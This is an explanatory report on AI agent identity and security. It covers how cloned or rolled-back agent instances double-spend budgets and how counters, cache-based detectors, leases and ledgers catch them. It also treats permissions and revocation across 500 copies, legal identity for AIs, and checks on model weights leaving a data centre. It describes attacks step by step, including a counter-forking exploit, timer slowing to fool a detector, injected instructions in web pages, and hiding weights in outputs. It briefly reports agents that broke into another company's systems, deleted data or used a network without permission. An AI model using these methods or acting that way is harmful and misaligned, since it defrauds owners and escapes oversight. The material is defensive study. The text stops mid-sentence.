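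## How can a duplicated or restored instance be detected?

If a key server also sends the purchasing agent's private key to a copy, two instances can sign valid payment requests. Every signature and hardware report is correct, so checking requests one at a time won't reveal the copy. An instance restarted from an old saved state has no record of its recent payments. To detect either a copy or a restart, the furniture maker or the payment service needs a record that copying or restarting the agent doesn't affect.

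### Spending the same budget twice

Suppose the agent may spend 20,000 euros a month. The payment service checks each invoice but relies on the agent to track the monthly total, and the agent stores the remaining amount in a file. The agent runs in a TEE, which encrypts the file with a key that only this program on this processor can use. A dishonest administrator of the machine therefore can't change the amount, but can keep old versions of the file.

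By the 20th of the month, the agent has paid five invoices of 4,000 euros, and the file shows a remaining budget of 0. In a rollback, the administrator stops the agent, restores the file from the 1st and restarts the agent. The old file decrypts correctly, so the agent has 20,000 euros to spend again. In a cloning attack, the administrator starts two instances from the same file on the 1st, and each spends 20,000 euros. In both cases, the furniture maker pays 40,000 euros instead of 20,000.

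Researchers call both of these forking attacks, because they split one history into two. Let *f* be the agent's program, *s*₀ the file on the 1st, and *i*₁ and *i*₂ two batches of invoices worth 20,000 euros each. An honest administrator gives the agent one batch after the other:

*s*₁ = *f*(*s*₀, *i*₁), then *s*₂ = *f*(*s*₁, *i*₂)

The agent refuses the second batch because no money is left in *s*₁. In both attacks, the program instead applies the second batch to the original file, computing *f*(*s*₀, *i*₂), and pays.

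The usual defence against rollback is a monotonic counter, a number in hardware that software can increase but never reduce. Suppose an agent with a spending budget saves its state in a file, and both the file and the counter contain 7 on the 1st. Each payment raises both by one, so by the 20th both contain 12. If an administrator then restores the old file, the restarted agent finds that 7 doesn't match 12 and refuses to run. But two instances started on the 1st both find 7 in each place, and if they check the counter only when they start, both can spend the budget.

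### Counters that stop rollback but not cloning

Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications*, examined 72 applications built on Intel SGX, an older TEE that isolates a single program, called an enclave, instead of a whole virtual machine. They found 14 that were vulnerable to cloning, meaning an attacker could run two instances at once. Of these, three used counters that stopped rollback, seven saved no state that could be rolled back, and four were vulnerable to rollback as well.

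Databases did worst, with nine of 14 open to cloning. If the furniture maker's customer list were in such a database, an attacker could connect two employees to different copies, and neither would see the other's changes. None of the seven machine-learning programs among the 72 applications was open to cloning, but the sample included no AI agents. Briongos and colleagues also left out 55 projects that lacked proper documentation, so the result is not an estimate for SGX software in general.

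One of the three applications with counters shows how cloning gets past them. BI-SGX lets researchers run calculations on private data. Other researchers had found a rollback attack on it and proposed labelling each saved item with a counter value, so that no two items could have the same label. Briongos and Soriente (2023), in *No Forking Way*, defeated this version as follows:

1. The counter stands at 7. The attacker starts two enclaves and gives each a different item to save.
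2. The first enclave raises the counter to 8, and the attacker pauses it.
3. The second enclave raises the counter to 9.
4. The attacker lets both continue. Both read the counter and get 9.
5. Both save their item under the label 9.

When a researcher later asks for item 9, the attacker can choose which one to supply. The attack works because raising the counter and reading it are separate steps. If the hardware returned the new value in the same step, the enclaves would get 8 and 9. That would fix the labels, but it would not stop the two purchasing agents that check the counter only when they start.

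Many cloud machines have no such counter. *CVM-Store* (2026), a storage system for protected virtual machines, therefore records its progress with a trusted party outside the machine. To save time, it does this in batches called epochs, and a dishonest host can still undo whatever the trusted party has not yet confirmed. The host can undo at most one epoch if the program waits for each confirmation, and up to two if the program keeps running while it waits. With one-second epochs, a rollback could erase up to two seconds of payments.

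### Why two enclaves look the same

An SGX report identifies an enclave by its measurement and its developer, which are the same for two enclaves running the same program on one machine. SGX derives the key for saved files from this identity and the processor, so if the key server sends a secret to one enclave and that enclave saves it, the other can read it. Intel acknowledges that SGX has no mechanism to tell the two apart, and questioning them doesn't distinguish them either.

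The attacker can't copy a running enclave's memory, because the hardware encrypts it and tracks which enclave each part belongs to. But the attacker can clone the enclave by starting the program again and giving it the saved file. This works only on the original machine, because a different machine can't decrypt the file.

### Detecting a copy through the processor's cache

An enclave can look for copies of itself through the hardware they share. In Briongos and Soriente's method, CloneBuster, it uses the cache, a small, fast memory shared by programs on the same processor. The cache in their test machine is divided into sets of 16 slots. The enclave fills, say, 12 slots in each of certain sets with its own data, then repeatedly measures how long the data takes to read.

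If the enclave is alone, its data usually stays in the cache and its reads are fast. A copy of the same program uses the same cache sets, and the two enclaves need 12 slots each in every one of those sets. Together they need 24, which is more than a set holds, so they push each other's data out and some reads become slow. The attacker can't avoid this by running the two in turns, because the first enclave's data is missing from the cache when it resumes.

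The method can also allow a certain number of instances. To permit *N* and detect one more, each fills *m* slots, where

16/(*N* + 1) < *m* ≤ 16/*N*

For two permitted instances, *m* can be 6. Two instances then use 12 slots, but a third raises the total to 18.

Briongos and colleagues report an F1 score of up to 0.99, even with another program making heavy use of the cache. The F1 score combines the share of copies detected with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1. In the earlier paper, with an image-processing program running in the background, a single measurement missed a copy 9.1% of the time and raised a false alarm 10.4% of the time. With 1,024 measurements, these rates fell to 1.2% and 2.0%. An agent that ran the 1,024-measurement check 500 times a day under that load would still raise about ten false alarms a day.

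An attacker can cause false alarms by filling the same part of the cache. This may stop the agent, but an attacker who controls the operating system can stop it anyway. A more serious weakness is that the enclave measures time with a second thread, which the attacker may be able to slow down so that slow reads appear fast. Briongos and Soriente suggested a countermeasure but did not include it in CloneBuster.

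CloneBuster also detects only copies on the same machine, because a copy on another server uses a different cache. This limit matters little if the agent's secrets exist only in files tied to one processor. But if the key server sends the secrets to every approved machine that requests them, two instances can run on separate servers without CloneBuster detecting them.

### A counter shared with the server

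The payment service can detect copies on different machines because they all have to contact it. It could give the agent a new random secret at each login and require that secret at the next one, much like a single-use refresh token. In this arrangement, called a ratcheting counter, each login moves both the agent and the service to the next secret. Suppose a thief copies the agent when both have reached secret number 41.

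| Event | Payment service | Original | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief copies the agent | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Copy logs in | 42 | 41 | 42 |
| Original tries to log in | 42, raises an alarm | 41, fails | 42 |

The service can infer from the failed login that two instances probably hold the agent's credentials, but not which one is genuine. Here the service has accepted the thief and rejected the furniture maker's agent, but if the original had logged in first, the copy would have failed in the same way. The service should therefore suspend both and contact the furniture maker through another channel.

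There is no alarm if the original never contacts the service again, for example because the thief switched it off or the furniture maker retired it. The copy can then continue to 43 and 44 and appear to be a normal customer. A copy that never contacts the service also goes unnoticed.

An honest agent can cause the same alarm. If it logs in with secret 41 and crashes before saving secret 42, it will present 41 again after restarting.

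Passkeys and security keys can have a simpler counter that is just a number. Under W3C's web standard for these devices, *Web Authentication*, a website stores the number from the last login and expects a higher one next time. If the number has not risen, someone may have cloned the device, but the device may also be faulty, or two logins may have arrived out of order. The standard states that this check can't show whether the clone or the original made the current login.

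ImperialViolet's *Signature counters* (2023) argues that merely rejecting that login achieves little, because an attacker will raise the number and try again, and a genuine user will assume there was a glitch and also retry. It recommends that the website lock the account and investigate. But every website its author had seen checking the counter treated a mismatch as a temporary error, and the author had never heard of the counter catching an attack. Passkeys that synchronise between devices omit the counter because all the devices would have to agree on one value.

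### Messaging apps with cloned phones

Messaging apps have a similar problem if someone copies a phone. *Clone Detection in Secure Messaging* (Cremers, Fairoze and colleagues, 2020) tested ten apps. In each test, two people exchanged messages, and the researchers then duplicated one person's device. The original device exchanged ten more messages and went offline, and then the clone tried to continue the conversation.

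Most of these apps change their encryption keys during a conversation, so the clone's keys should have been out of date. But in six of the ten, including WhatsApp and Viber, the clone could send and receive messages without either side getting an error. Signal and Wire blocked messages in both directions, while Olvid blocked only those from the clone. Skype ended the conversation and told both sides. The tests used versions from around 2019, so the apps may behave differently now.

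Cremers and colleagues attribute the six failures to a trade-off with usability, and developers of one popular app confirmed this. People replace their phones and lose their old keys, and an old phone may send a message but fail to save its new state. If an app lets these people start again easily, someone using a clone can pretend to have had the same problem.

One proposal for messaging apps adds a counter to each message, along with an authentication code made with a key from the start of the session. Together these take 36 bytes. The recipient's app raises an alarm if the code is wrong or the counter is lower than the last one received. It accepts a repeated number because an honest phone that failed to save its state may send one. A computer-checked proof shows that, if messages arrive in order, the app raises an alarm only when someone has cloned the sender's device.

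The proof doesn't guarantee that every clone causes an alarm, and no method of this kind can. A clone that only listens sends nothing to check. A clone that acts immediately after the copying and reuses the latest number also passes, because it looks like a phone that failed to save. Even after an alarm, the recipient doesn't know whether the clone or the original sent the message. *Defending Against Attack on the Cloned* (2024) presents a later change to Signal's protocol, with a security proof for a stronger attacker, who controls the network and has once copied all of a phone's secrets.

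### Registries, leases and ledgers

All these counters raise an alarm only after both instances have acted, and by then a copy may have spent the whole budget. To prevent this, the furniture maker can require each instance to get permission before it acts.

A registry of approved keys can expose a duplicated or restored instance if it lists only one key for the agent and no instance ever saves its private key. Each instance then has to create a new key pair when it starts, so the key of a second instance started from the same files is not in the registry. *The Forking Way* (Wilde, Gruel and colleagues, 2024) describes how this protects Twilight, a payment network built on enclaves. If an attacker gives an encrypted payment to two copies of an enclave, only the copy whose public key the sender used can decrypt it.

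After a crash, someone has to remove the old key from the registry and approve a new one. If this is automatic, a thief can start a copy, report that the original has crashed and register the copy's key. A new key also doesn't stop a rollback, since the instance may still load an old file.

An exclusive lease limits how long permission lasts. Suppose a lease service gives the purchasing agent lease 17 from 10:00 to 10:01, and no other instance can get a lease until it expires. At 10:00:50, the cloud provider pauses the agent's machine. A second instance gets lease 18 at 10:01. When the first machine resumes at 10:03, its clock may still show 10:00:50, so the agent sends a payment request under lease 17. To refuse the request, the payment service has to detect that lease 18 exists. It could check with the lease service on every request, or the lease service could notify it of each new lease.

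A copy that includes the agent's memory also has its key and lease number, so both the original and the copy can act until 10:01. If each renewal also supplies a new secret, only one of them can renew, but the lease service can't determine whether the one that renewed is the original.

A replicated ledger is a list of events that several computers store and agree on. The agent records each new state there, and the ledger accepts it only if it follows the latest one. If two instances try to add a successor to state 41, the ledger accepts one and rejects the other, as happened with Suzuki's blockchain agent. Public ledgers can be slow for this purpose. Wilde and colleagues report that Ethereum updates every 12 seconds on average and Bitcoin every ten minutes.

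| Method | What it assumes | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | its operator is honest, its list is current and every verifier checks it | a verifier accepts an old or false key |
| Exclusive lease | the same, and the payment service knows which lease is current | a paused instance acts after its lease has ended |
| Replicated ledger | enough of its computers are honest, and the instance can reach one of them | an attacker shows each copy a different history |

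The registry or ledger can itself be rolled back or forked. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report about Vault, a program for storing secrets, in which a single-use token reappeared after someone restored the server from a snapshot. An attacker who clones Narrator, a group of enclaves that protects other enclaves from forking, can also fork the programs it protects. To prevent this, Narrator registers each of its machines on a blockchain at startup, but a temporary split in the blockchain could let an attacker register two enclaves on one machine.

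A ledger isn't enough if programs can answer without consulting it. Wilde and colleagues reviewed 29 blockchain systems that use TEEs and found new attacks on three in commercial use: Phala, Secret Network and Ten. In Phala, the operator of a machine could run two instances of the same program and choose which one answered a customer, even if that instance had out-of-date information. Customers can detect an out-of-date instance if each answer states the latest ledger entry the program has processed and they compare it with the ledger themselves.

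Programs that use randomness have another weakness. If a program draws a lottery winner, its operator can run several copies and publish only the result they like best. An operator could probably do the same with copies of the purchasing agent, much like the intruder who resubmits a doubtful invoice until the agent approves it. To prevent this, Wilde and colleagues propose that the customers agree in advance on the key of the one instance whose answer will count.

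### Agents that are paused, restored and run in parallel

These experiments on enclaves, phones and blockchains did not involve AI agents, so applying their results to agents is largely inference. The main difference is that phones are rarely cloned, while operators routinely restore and duplicate agents. LangGraph, the agent framework from the double-payment attack, saves the agent's state after every step and by default sets no limit on the number of saved states. According to Wu and colleagues, a developer can continue from any saved state or start a new branch there.

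With a ratcheting counter, each of these restores could look like a theft. If the furniture maker restored its agent ten times a day, each time from a state older than its last login, the counter would raise 3,650 false alarms a year. Staff could easily miss a real theft among them and might start to ignore the alarms, as websites do with signature counters. Parallel branches would have the same problem as synchronised passkeys. If ten branches started from secret 41, the first to log in would get secret 42 and the other nine would fail to log in. Each branch that is allowed to act would therefore need its own key and counter.

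For planned restores, the software that manages the agent could cancel the old instance's session and give the restored one the current secret. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) describes a similar approach for moving an enclave between machines. The counter on the new machine starts at zero, so the software adds the old machine's value to it. If this value doesn't load correctly, the program stops.

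Passing on the secret would prevent the false alarm, but the restored agent would still have no record of its recent payments, so it would also need a list of everything it had done since the state was saved. An employee who is allowed to restore the agent could abuse this procedure, so a second person should approve restores that give access to money.

Restoring only part of an agent can cause a different error. Wu and colleagues describe an agent that removes malware from a set of files, scans them and records that they are clean. If a restore brings back the old files but keeps the agent's later record, the agent may release the infected files as verified. The software could detect this by storing the same counter value with both the files and the record, because the two values would differ after such a restore.

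CloneBuster seems unsuitable for checking a whole agent in most cases, since an agent's instances can run on many servers. It might suit a small enclave that holds the agent's key and signs its payments, provided the key never leaves the enclave's machine.

The monthly budget is simpler to enforce if the payment service keeps the total itself. Restoring or copying the agent then doesn't reset the amount, and the limit also holds if several authorised instances share it. But many services that agents use keep no such record, and agent software rarely makes up for this. Zheng and colleagues looked at 12 major frameworks and found none that ensured an action would take effect exactly once. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll an agent back, and it calls rollback the least studied operation on an agent's memory.

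Zheng and colleagues propose ACRFence, a program that sits between the agent and its tools and logs every irreversible action. After a restore, a small language model compares each new request with the log. If the agent repeats a request to pay the timber merchant 4,200 euros under a new reference number, ACRFence returns the old receipt without paying. If the recipient is different, it blocks the request until someone explicitly starts a new branch. If the agent submits an approval that has already been used, ACRFence responds that the approval is no longer valid.

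They have not yet built ACRFence, and acknowledge that the language model could make mistakes or that an attacker could deceive it. For example, it might treat two genuine invoices for 4,200 euros from the same merchant as one. The log would also have to be stored outside anything the furniture maker restores, or restoring a snapshot of the whole machine would bring back an old log with the old agent.

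## How should identities and permissions be assigned when many copies are authorised?

Most copies of an agent exist because its owner started them. Suppose the furniture maker needs hinges, screws and glue from hundreds of American web shops and starts 500 instances of its purchasing agent, one for each order. All 500 run the same model with the same instructions, and all are genuine. When a request arrives, the payment service must check whether it comes from an approved instance and what that instance may do.

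Companies already manage large numbers of software identities. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million software identities, which found 144 for every human identity.

### Naming the model, the deployment and the instance

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, made an early proposal for naming individual instances. They compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one particular Boeing 747 and leads to its maintenance history. In their basic version, an identifier has two parts:

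system_identifier:instance_identifier

All instances of a system share the first part of the ID, and the second part is unique to each instance. The ID also links to a description of the system, a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this instance or were created by it.

The furniture maker rents its model, so it helps to split the first part again, into the model and the company's own deployment of it, with its particular instructions and tools. Each identifier is useful for different things:

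| Identifier | What the payment service can log | What it can limit | What it can revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | which model the agent reportedly uses | use of a model with a known fault | every customer's agents on that model |
| Deployment | all payments by the purchasing agent | the agent's total spending | all 500 instances |
| Instance | which execution sent a request | one instance's spending | one instance, while 499 continue |

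Chan and colleagues also suggest when an instance should get a new ID. If a user returns to an earlier answer and continues in two directions, each branch gets its own ID with a link to their common ancestor. For an instance reloaded from a saved state, they tentatively prefer to keep the old ID, because its past incidents are still relevant. They also allow a new ID linked to the old one, which is safer for payments because the payment service can tell the two executions apart.

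An ID alone doesn't prove identity, since anyone can type it. Chan and colleagues list three attacks: altering an ID on its way to the verifier, inventing one in someone else's name, and attaching a genuine ID to a different instance. Signatures stop the first two. To stop the third, each instance needs its own private key, but a copy that has the key can still use the ID.

In 2024, Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experiments with agent IDs, starting with uses such as large payments. They wanted services to stay open to agents without IDs, perhaps with a cap on how many requests those agents could make. They also warned that services could use a long-lived ID to track a person's agent across sites, as they track people with cookies.

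The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) recommends a unique, short-lived identity for every agent. In *Back to the Future*, a post on NIST's cybersecurity blog, Fisher (2026) argues that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates them. Many people instead give agents their personal passwords, so a service can't tell the agent from the person.

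### One spending limit for 500 instances

If each of the 500 instances may spend 1,000 dollars, together they may spend 500,000 dollars. If the furniture maker wants to cap the total at 1,000 dollars, it could divide the money equally. This needs no shared record of spending, but each instance would get only 2 dollars. An instance sent for a 40-dollar box of hinges could not buy it, even if the other 499 spent nothing.

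A shared limit lets any instance use the money, but then someone has to keep one record for all of them. The payment service is the natural place for it, as it was for the monthly budget. The service approves a new request only if

spent + reserved + new request ≤ 1,000

The service has to check the shared limit and update the spending record in one step that nothing can interrupt. Suppose the instances have spent 700 dollars and two of them each request another 200. If two of the service's servers both read "700" before either writes a new figure, both approve, and the total reaches 1,100. If each server must finish its update before the next one reads the record, the first request raises the total to 900 and the service refuses the second. Without that rule, in the worst case, all 500 instances make their first request while the record still shows zero, and the shared limit is no better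 than 500 separate ones.

The "reserved" amount covers payments in progress. When the service approves a payment of 200 dollars, it reserves the money, then counts it as spent if the payment succeeds or releases it if the payment fails. Each reservation's record needs the instance's identifier, the amount and a reference number, so that the service recognises a repeated request and doesn't pay it again. If an instance crashes during a payment, the service must find out whether the payment went through before releasing the money. Releasing it automatically after ten minutes could push the total over the limit if the payment was only slow.

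With the shared limit alone, one faulty instance could spend all 1,000 dollars on its first order. If the furniture maker adds a limit of 100 dollars per instance, at least ten instances would have to go wrong to use up the budget. The instance limit also restricts a thief who copies one instance to the 100 dollars that the copy shares with the original. A thief who can start new approved instances gets another 100 dollars with each one, so the shared limit is still needed to cap the total.

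The shared limit holds only if every payment goes through the same record. If the instances can use two payment services that each allow 1,000 dollars, they can spend 2,000. The furniture maker could divide the budget between the services, for example 600 dollars and 400 dollars, or require both to get approval from a single server before each payment.

### Permissions for helpers

An instance can also start helpers of its own. Suppose the instance that buys hinges may spend 100 dollars at five approved shops until 6 p.m. It starts a helper to order from one of those shops, for at most 40 dollars, within the next hour. That helper starts another one to compare hinge sizes in the shop's catalogue, which requires no money at all. If *P*₀, *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the sets of actions open to the instance and its two helpers, then

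*P*₀ ⊇ *P*₁ ⊇ *P*₂

so each set contains the next. The helper that reads the catalogue is the one most likely to meet hidden instructions in a web page. If they take it over, it has no permission to pay anyone. If permissions could grow from one step to the next, an agent without the right to pay could get around this by starting a helper that had it.

Spending limits need an extra rule. If the instance has a 100-dollar limit and gives the same limit to each of ten helpers, together they can spend 1,000 dollars. Either the helpers' limits must add up to no more than 100 dollars, or a shared record must count all their spending against a single 100-dollar limit.

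When a helper requests a payment, it should present a chain of signed permissions, from the company to the instance and from the instance to the helper. The payment service checks each signature and confirms that no permission grants more than the one before it. It also checks that every permission is still valid and that the last one names the key that signed the request.

No deployed standard covers all of this. According to Otsuka and colleagues, OAuth 2.0, the usual standard for giving one program limited access to another, handles a single step of delegation well but has no way to link several. Fisher points to Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development that is meant to carry permissions along a chain of people and agents and narrow them along the way. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth, already lets a program request something as specific as "pay this shop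 up to 40 dollars" instead of general access to payments.

Records of which AI instance started which also help investigators. Chan and colleagues describe a scenario in which an agent creates helpers at several AI providers and has them make scam calls. The telephone company stores each helper's ID with the call, and the police follow the links back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could probably trace the helpers' internet addresses instead, so the IDs might only save time. A user can also break the link by copying an old conversation into a new instance by hand.

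### Stopping one copy or all of them

Suppose the payment service suspects that someone has copied one of the 500 instances, for example because two machines have used the same single-use login secret. The furniture maker can respond in several ways:

| What it cancels | What stops | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One instance's own key | that instance and its copy | the thief starts another instance |
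| A key that all 500 share | all 500, until they receive a new key | the copy receives the new key too |
| The whole deployment's permission | all 500 and any new ones | the thief still has passwords for other services |

If every instance has its own key, cancelling a suspect key interrupts only one order. If all 500 share a key, cancelling it stops 500 orders, so staff may hesitate until they are sure, and the unauthorised copy can keep spending while they wait.

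The right choice depends on how the thief made the copy. If malware took one machine's files, cancelling that instance's key may be enough. If a key server gave a key to an unapproved machine, the next copy will get its own key, so the furniture maker should stop the whole deployment until it has repaired the server.

Some orders will be half finished when the key stops working, and a replacement copy that starts from old records could pay for them again. The payment service should therefore refuse new requests immediately but finish recording earlier ones, and the replacement should check that record before making any payments.

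Cancelling a permission also takes effect only at services that check for the cancellation. A service that checks only a certificate accepts the instance until the certificate expires, and one that checks only a helper's own permission may keep serving the helper after its parent has lost the right to act. Chan and colleagues note that if one website cancels a malfunctioning agent's token, the agent can still use other websites, which know it by different tokens. With a common ID, the websites could report the same agent to the company that runs it, which could then shut it down. Booth and colleagues mention SCIM, a standard companies use to create and remove accounts across many systems, as a possible way to revoke an agent's identity in all of them.

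The Coalition for Secure AI also recommends isolating a compromised agent. Cutting its network connection blocks its access even to services that haven't yet received the revocation. But the furniture maker can do this only on machines it controls, so isolation won't stop a copy that a thief runs on a rented server.

### When an approved instance does the wrong thing

Something can go wrong even if all 500 instances are genuine. One of the web shops might hide a sentence in its product page telling AI buyers to order forty boxes instead of one. Every identity check would still pass, as with the hidden text in the timber merchant's invoice, so only checks on the action itself, such as the 100-dollar limit, can help.

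Chan and colleagues describe a way to warn others about hijacked instances. A trusted third party reads an instance's conversation as it happens, looks for injected instructions, and adds a certificate to the instance's ID if it finds none. The third party would see the whole conversation, including confidential data. The certificate would also cover only the text checked so far, and the next web page the instance reads could contain an attack.

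The furniture maker could ask an employee to approve every purchase, but if each of the 500 instances asks four times a day, the employee would get 2,000 requests a day. At 15 seconds each, answering them would take more than eight hours. Fisher warns that people who receive too many requests start to click "allow" without reading them. Attackers already exploit this habit by sending someone login prompts until they accept one. Asking only about unusual purchases, such as those from a new shop, would be more sensible.

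An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. Fisher writes that agents given a broad goal may pursue it in unexpected ways and delete whole collections of data, and that even a tightly restricted agent may exploit a security flaw or use credentials that someone left unsecured. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation of OpenAI agents that had broken into another company's systems. OpenAI had started and authorised those agents.

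Security rules often assume that whoever causes an incident was unauthorised. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that US federal definitions of a security incident don't fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. A company that follows such definitions closely might not report the forty boxes of hinges, or a much worse case, as an incident.

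### NIST's project on agent identity

In a February 2026 concept paper, NIST proposed a project to show how companies can apply existing identity standards to agents. The project would produce a practice guide with example systems built from commercial products. In the paper, NIST asks how to identify agents, issue and revoke their keys, link an agent's actions to a human's approval, and limit the damage after a prompt injection succeeds.

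The project's first phase covers how companies control their own agents. Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. The project could therefore help the furniture maker manage its 500 instances before it helps a web shop deal with an unknown buyer's agent.

The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). That announcement of a talk scheduled for 10 November still called the project "planned". Fisher's August post drew on the responses and advised companies to start with existing standards, including short-lived credentials and tokens that work only with a private key. A second post, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), followed on 27 October.

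In September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines, prepared with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, for protecting tokens in general from misuse. The guidelines cover how federal agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens (Jadhav, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, 2026). This should help with stolen tokens, whether a person or an agent was using them.

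In August the intelligence official Doug Cossa said that the US government had no unified system across agencies for establishing the identity of its own AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

### Counting agents for liability

If one of the 500 instances causes damage, a court may have to decide who is responsible. Otsuka and colleagues found no country with a liability framework for autonomous AI agents. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that the law first needs a way to identify which AI acted, and that this is hard when agents can copy themselves, merge and disappear.

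In one hypothetical case, a householder in 2030 has a Claude app that offers to speed up a slow internet connection. The householder accepts, and Claude starts 17 copies of itself and works with agents based on other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI finds that the household has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The records name a version of Claude that nobody claims, and some of the other agents no longer exist. The 18 Claudes could count as one agent because they started out identical, or as 18 because each had its own task and memory.

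Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity connects an AI's action to a responsible human, much as banks must know who owns an account. Chan and colleagues' IDs could provide thin identity if they link to the user. "Thick" identity distinguishes AI agents from each other as lasting actors with consistent goals, so that the law can reward or punish the agents themselves.

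Their case for thick identity rests on the limits of human liability. The person behind an agent may be abroad, bankrupt or impossible to find. Even a careful owner can't foresee or watch every decision, and watching them all would defeat the purpose of having an agent. They compare holding only the human liable to a legal system that could punish an employer for a worker's crimes but never the worker. A penalty would deter an AI only if it set back that AI's own goals, so the law must be able to tell which AI to penalise.

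They propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. Its owners would be publicly known, which would establish thin identity. Every official act would need the company's digital certificate. An AI manager would hold the certificate and could give narrower permissions to other AIs, as the purchasing agent does with its helpers. If all 18 Claudes acted under one A-corp's certificate, the law could treat them as a single actor without deciding how many minds or programs there were.

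Thick identity is supposed to develop by itself. Every AI needs computing power, and an A-corp would own the money that pays for it. Its managers would lose that money if they gave control to an AI with different goals, or if a court ordered the A-corp to pay damages. They would therefore choose their helpers carefully and avoid breaking the law, and badly run A-corps would go bankrupt. Even if this prediction about how AIs would respond to incentives is correct in the long run, a badly run A-corp could do a lot of harm before its money ran out. A copy with a stolen certificate could also act in the A-corp's name.

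Other legal scholars see no need to make AIs answerable. Arbel and colleagues quote Jack Balkin's view that the key question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings when AI systems cause harm. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, note that courts have long inferred or even invented intentions to assign responsibility. A court could therefore treat an AI's conduct as intentional and attribute it to the people behind the AI, without giving the AI legal status. Arbel and colleagues reply to this kind of view that owners often can't prevent the harm. They also reply that their proposal doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious.

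Lynn LoPucki, whom they also discuss, has argued for banning companies run by algorithms because they would mostly be useful to criminals. Whether humans must own these companies matters because a company without a human owner would lack even thin identity. Pearson (2026) reports in *One AI, two AI, red AI, blue AI* that in June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, offered AI systems a "non-human corporation" in which human shareholders would be optional. Pearson also reports an objection from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that an AI chief executive facing bankruptcy would do anything to avoid it. If he is right, the threat of losing its money, which is meant to keep an A-corp within the law, could push its managers to break the law.

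For the furniture maker's 500 instances, thin identity would probably be enough to settle most disputes. The instances all work for one company that a supplier can already sue, and the payment service's records show which instance placed which order. Thick identity would matter more for an agent that had run for years with its own money and little supervision, especially if its owner had disappeared.

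## What can be done about copies that run outside the owner's control?

Suppose a thief copies the furniture maker's purchasing agent to a rented server, and the furniture maker notices and cancels the agent's key. The payment service now refuses the copy's requests. In Syros and colleagues' registry, deactivating the agent also keeps other agents from looking it up. But the copy is still running, and it can email a small sawmill that has never used certificates, order 200 oak boards on credit in the furniture maker's name, and have them sent to a warehouse the thief has rented. It has the agent's memory, so it can complain about last month's late delivery. Cancelling the key doesn't protect the sawmill, but the sawmill could expose the fraud by phoning the number on an old invoice.

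Authentication protects only those who check for a credential that the copy lacks. To stop the copy, someone has to prevent the theft or find the copy afterwards and get its host to shut it down. The furniture maker rents its model, so the model's developer and whoever hosts the model are responsible for guarding the weights.

### Keeping the weights encrypted

A developer can encrypt the weights and release the key to a machine only after attestation, as the furniture maker could do with its agent's files. But the machine has to decrypt the weights to use them, so they also need protection while they are in its memory.

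Confidential mode on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs protects the weights in GPU memory and on the links between processors, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). *CloakLM* (2026) argues that weights in GPU memory need more protection than confidential mode provides. Serving software stores the weights in large, continuous blocks and reads them in a predictable order, so an attacker who reaches that memory can reconstruct the model. CloakLM therefore scatters the weights across the memory. Neither measure helps against an attacker who uses a forged hardware report to get the decryption key, which TEE.fail makes possible.

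Weights are harder to protect on phones, cars and other devices in customers' hands. *Tessera* (2026) gives three reasons: the customer can open the device, its operating system gives attackers more ways in, and its main processor and AI chip often share one memory. On one such device, a test recovered all the weights of three small models without exploiting any flaw. The paper's system, Tessera, decrypts weights only inside the AI chip, at the moment of use.

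*Amulet* (2025) is for devices whose owner controls the GPU. After attestation, the device downloads the encrypted weights, and its TEE decrypts and scrambles them. The GPU applies the scrambled weights to disguised inputs, and the TEE recovers the real answer. Some similar schemes save time by scrambling only part of the weights, but according to *MirageNet* (2026), an attacker can then keep the unscrambled part and retrain the rest.

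Encryption doesn't prevent distillation, which needs only the model's answers. In September 2026, three US agencies said that six China-based companies had distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, as reported in eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

### Checking what leaves the data centre

Large models take up hundreds of gigabytes or more, so a developer can make theft harder by limiting outgoing traffic. But the server that runs the model has to send answers to customers, and an intruder who controls it could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking text. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, showed how to limit this:

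1. A gateway logs every question and answer, along with the seed for the model's random draws.
2. A separate verification server picks logged answers at random and recomputes them with a trusted copy of the model, using Token-DiFR.
3. For each position in an answer, it works out which tokens an honest server could have returned, allowing for rounding differences.
4. Security staff investigate answers that contain other tokens.

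If an honest server could have returned only one token at a position, that token can't carry a hidden message. If it could have returned *k* tokens, an intruder who wants to avoid detection can hide at most log₂ *k* bits there. In the experiments, rounding left more than one possibility at only about 2% of positions. A 500-token answer would have about ten such positions, and with two possibilities at each, it could hide at most about 10 bits. Without a check, an intruder could choose freely among 131,072 tokens and hide 17 bits at every position, or 8,500 in all.

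For the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, Rinberg and colleagues report that an intruder could use less than 0.5% of the traffic, at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. (The paper's abstract gives the false-alarm rate as 10⁻², which would be 1%.) If the model takes up 1 terabyte and the server sends out 1 terabyte a day, stealing it takes at least

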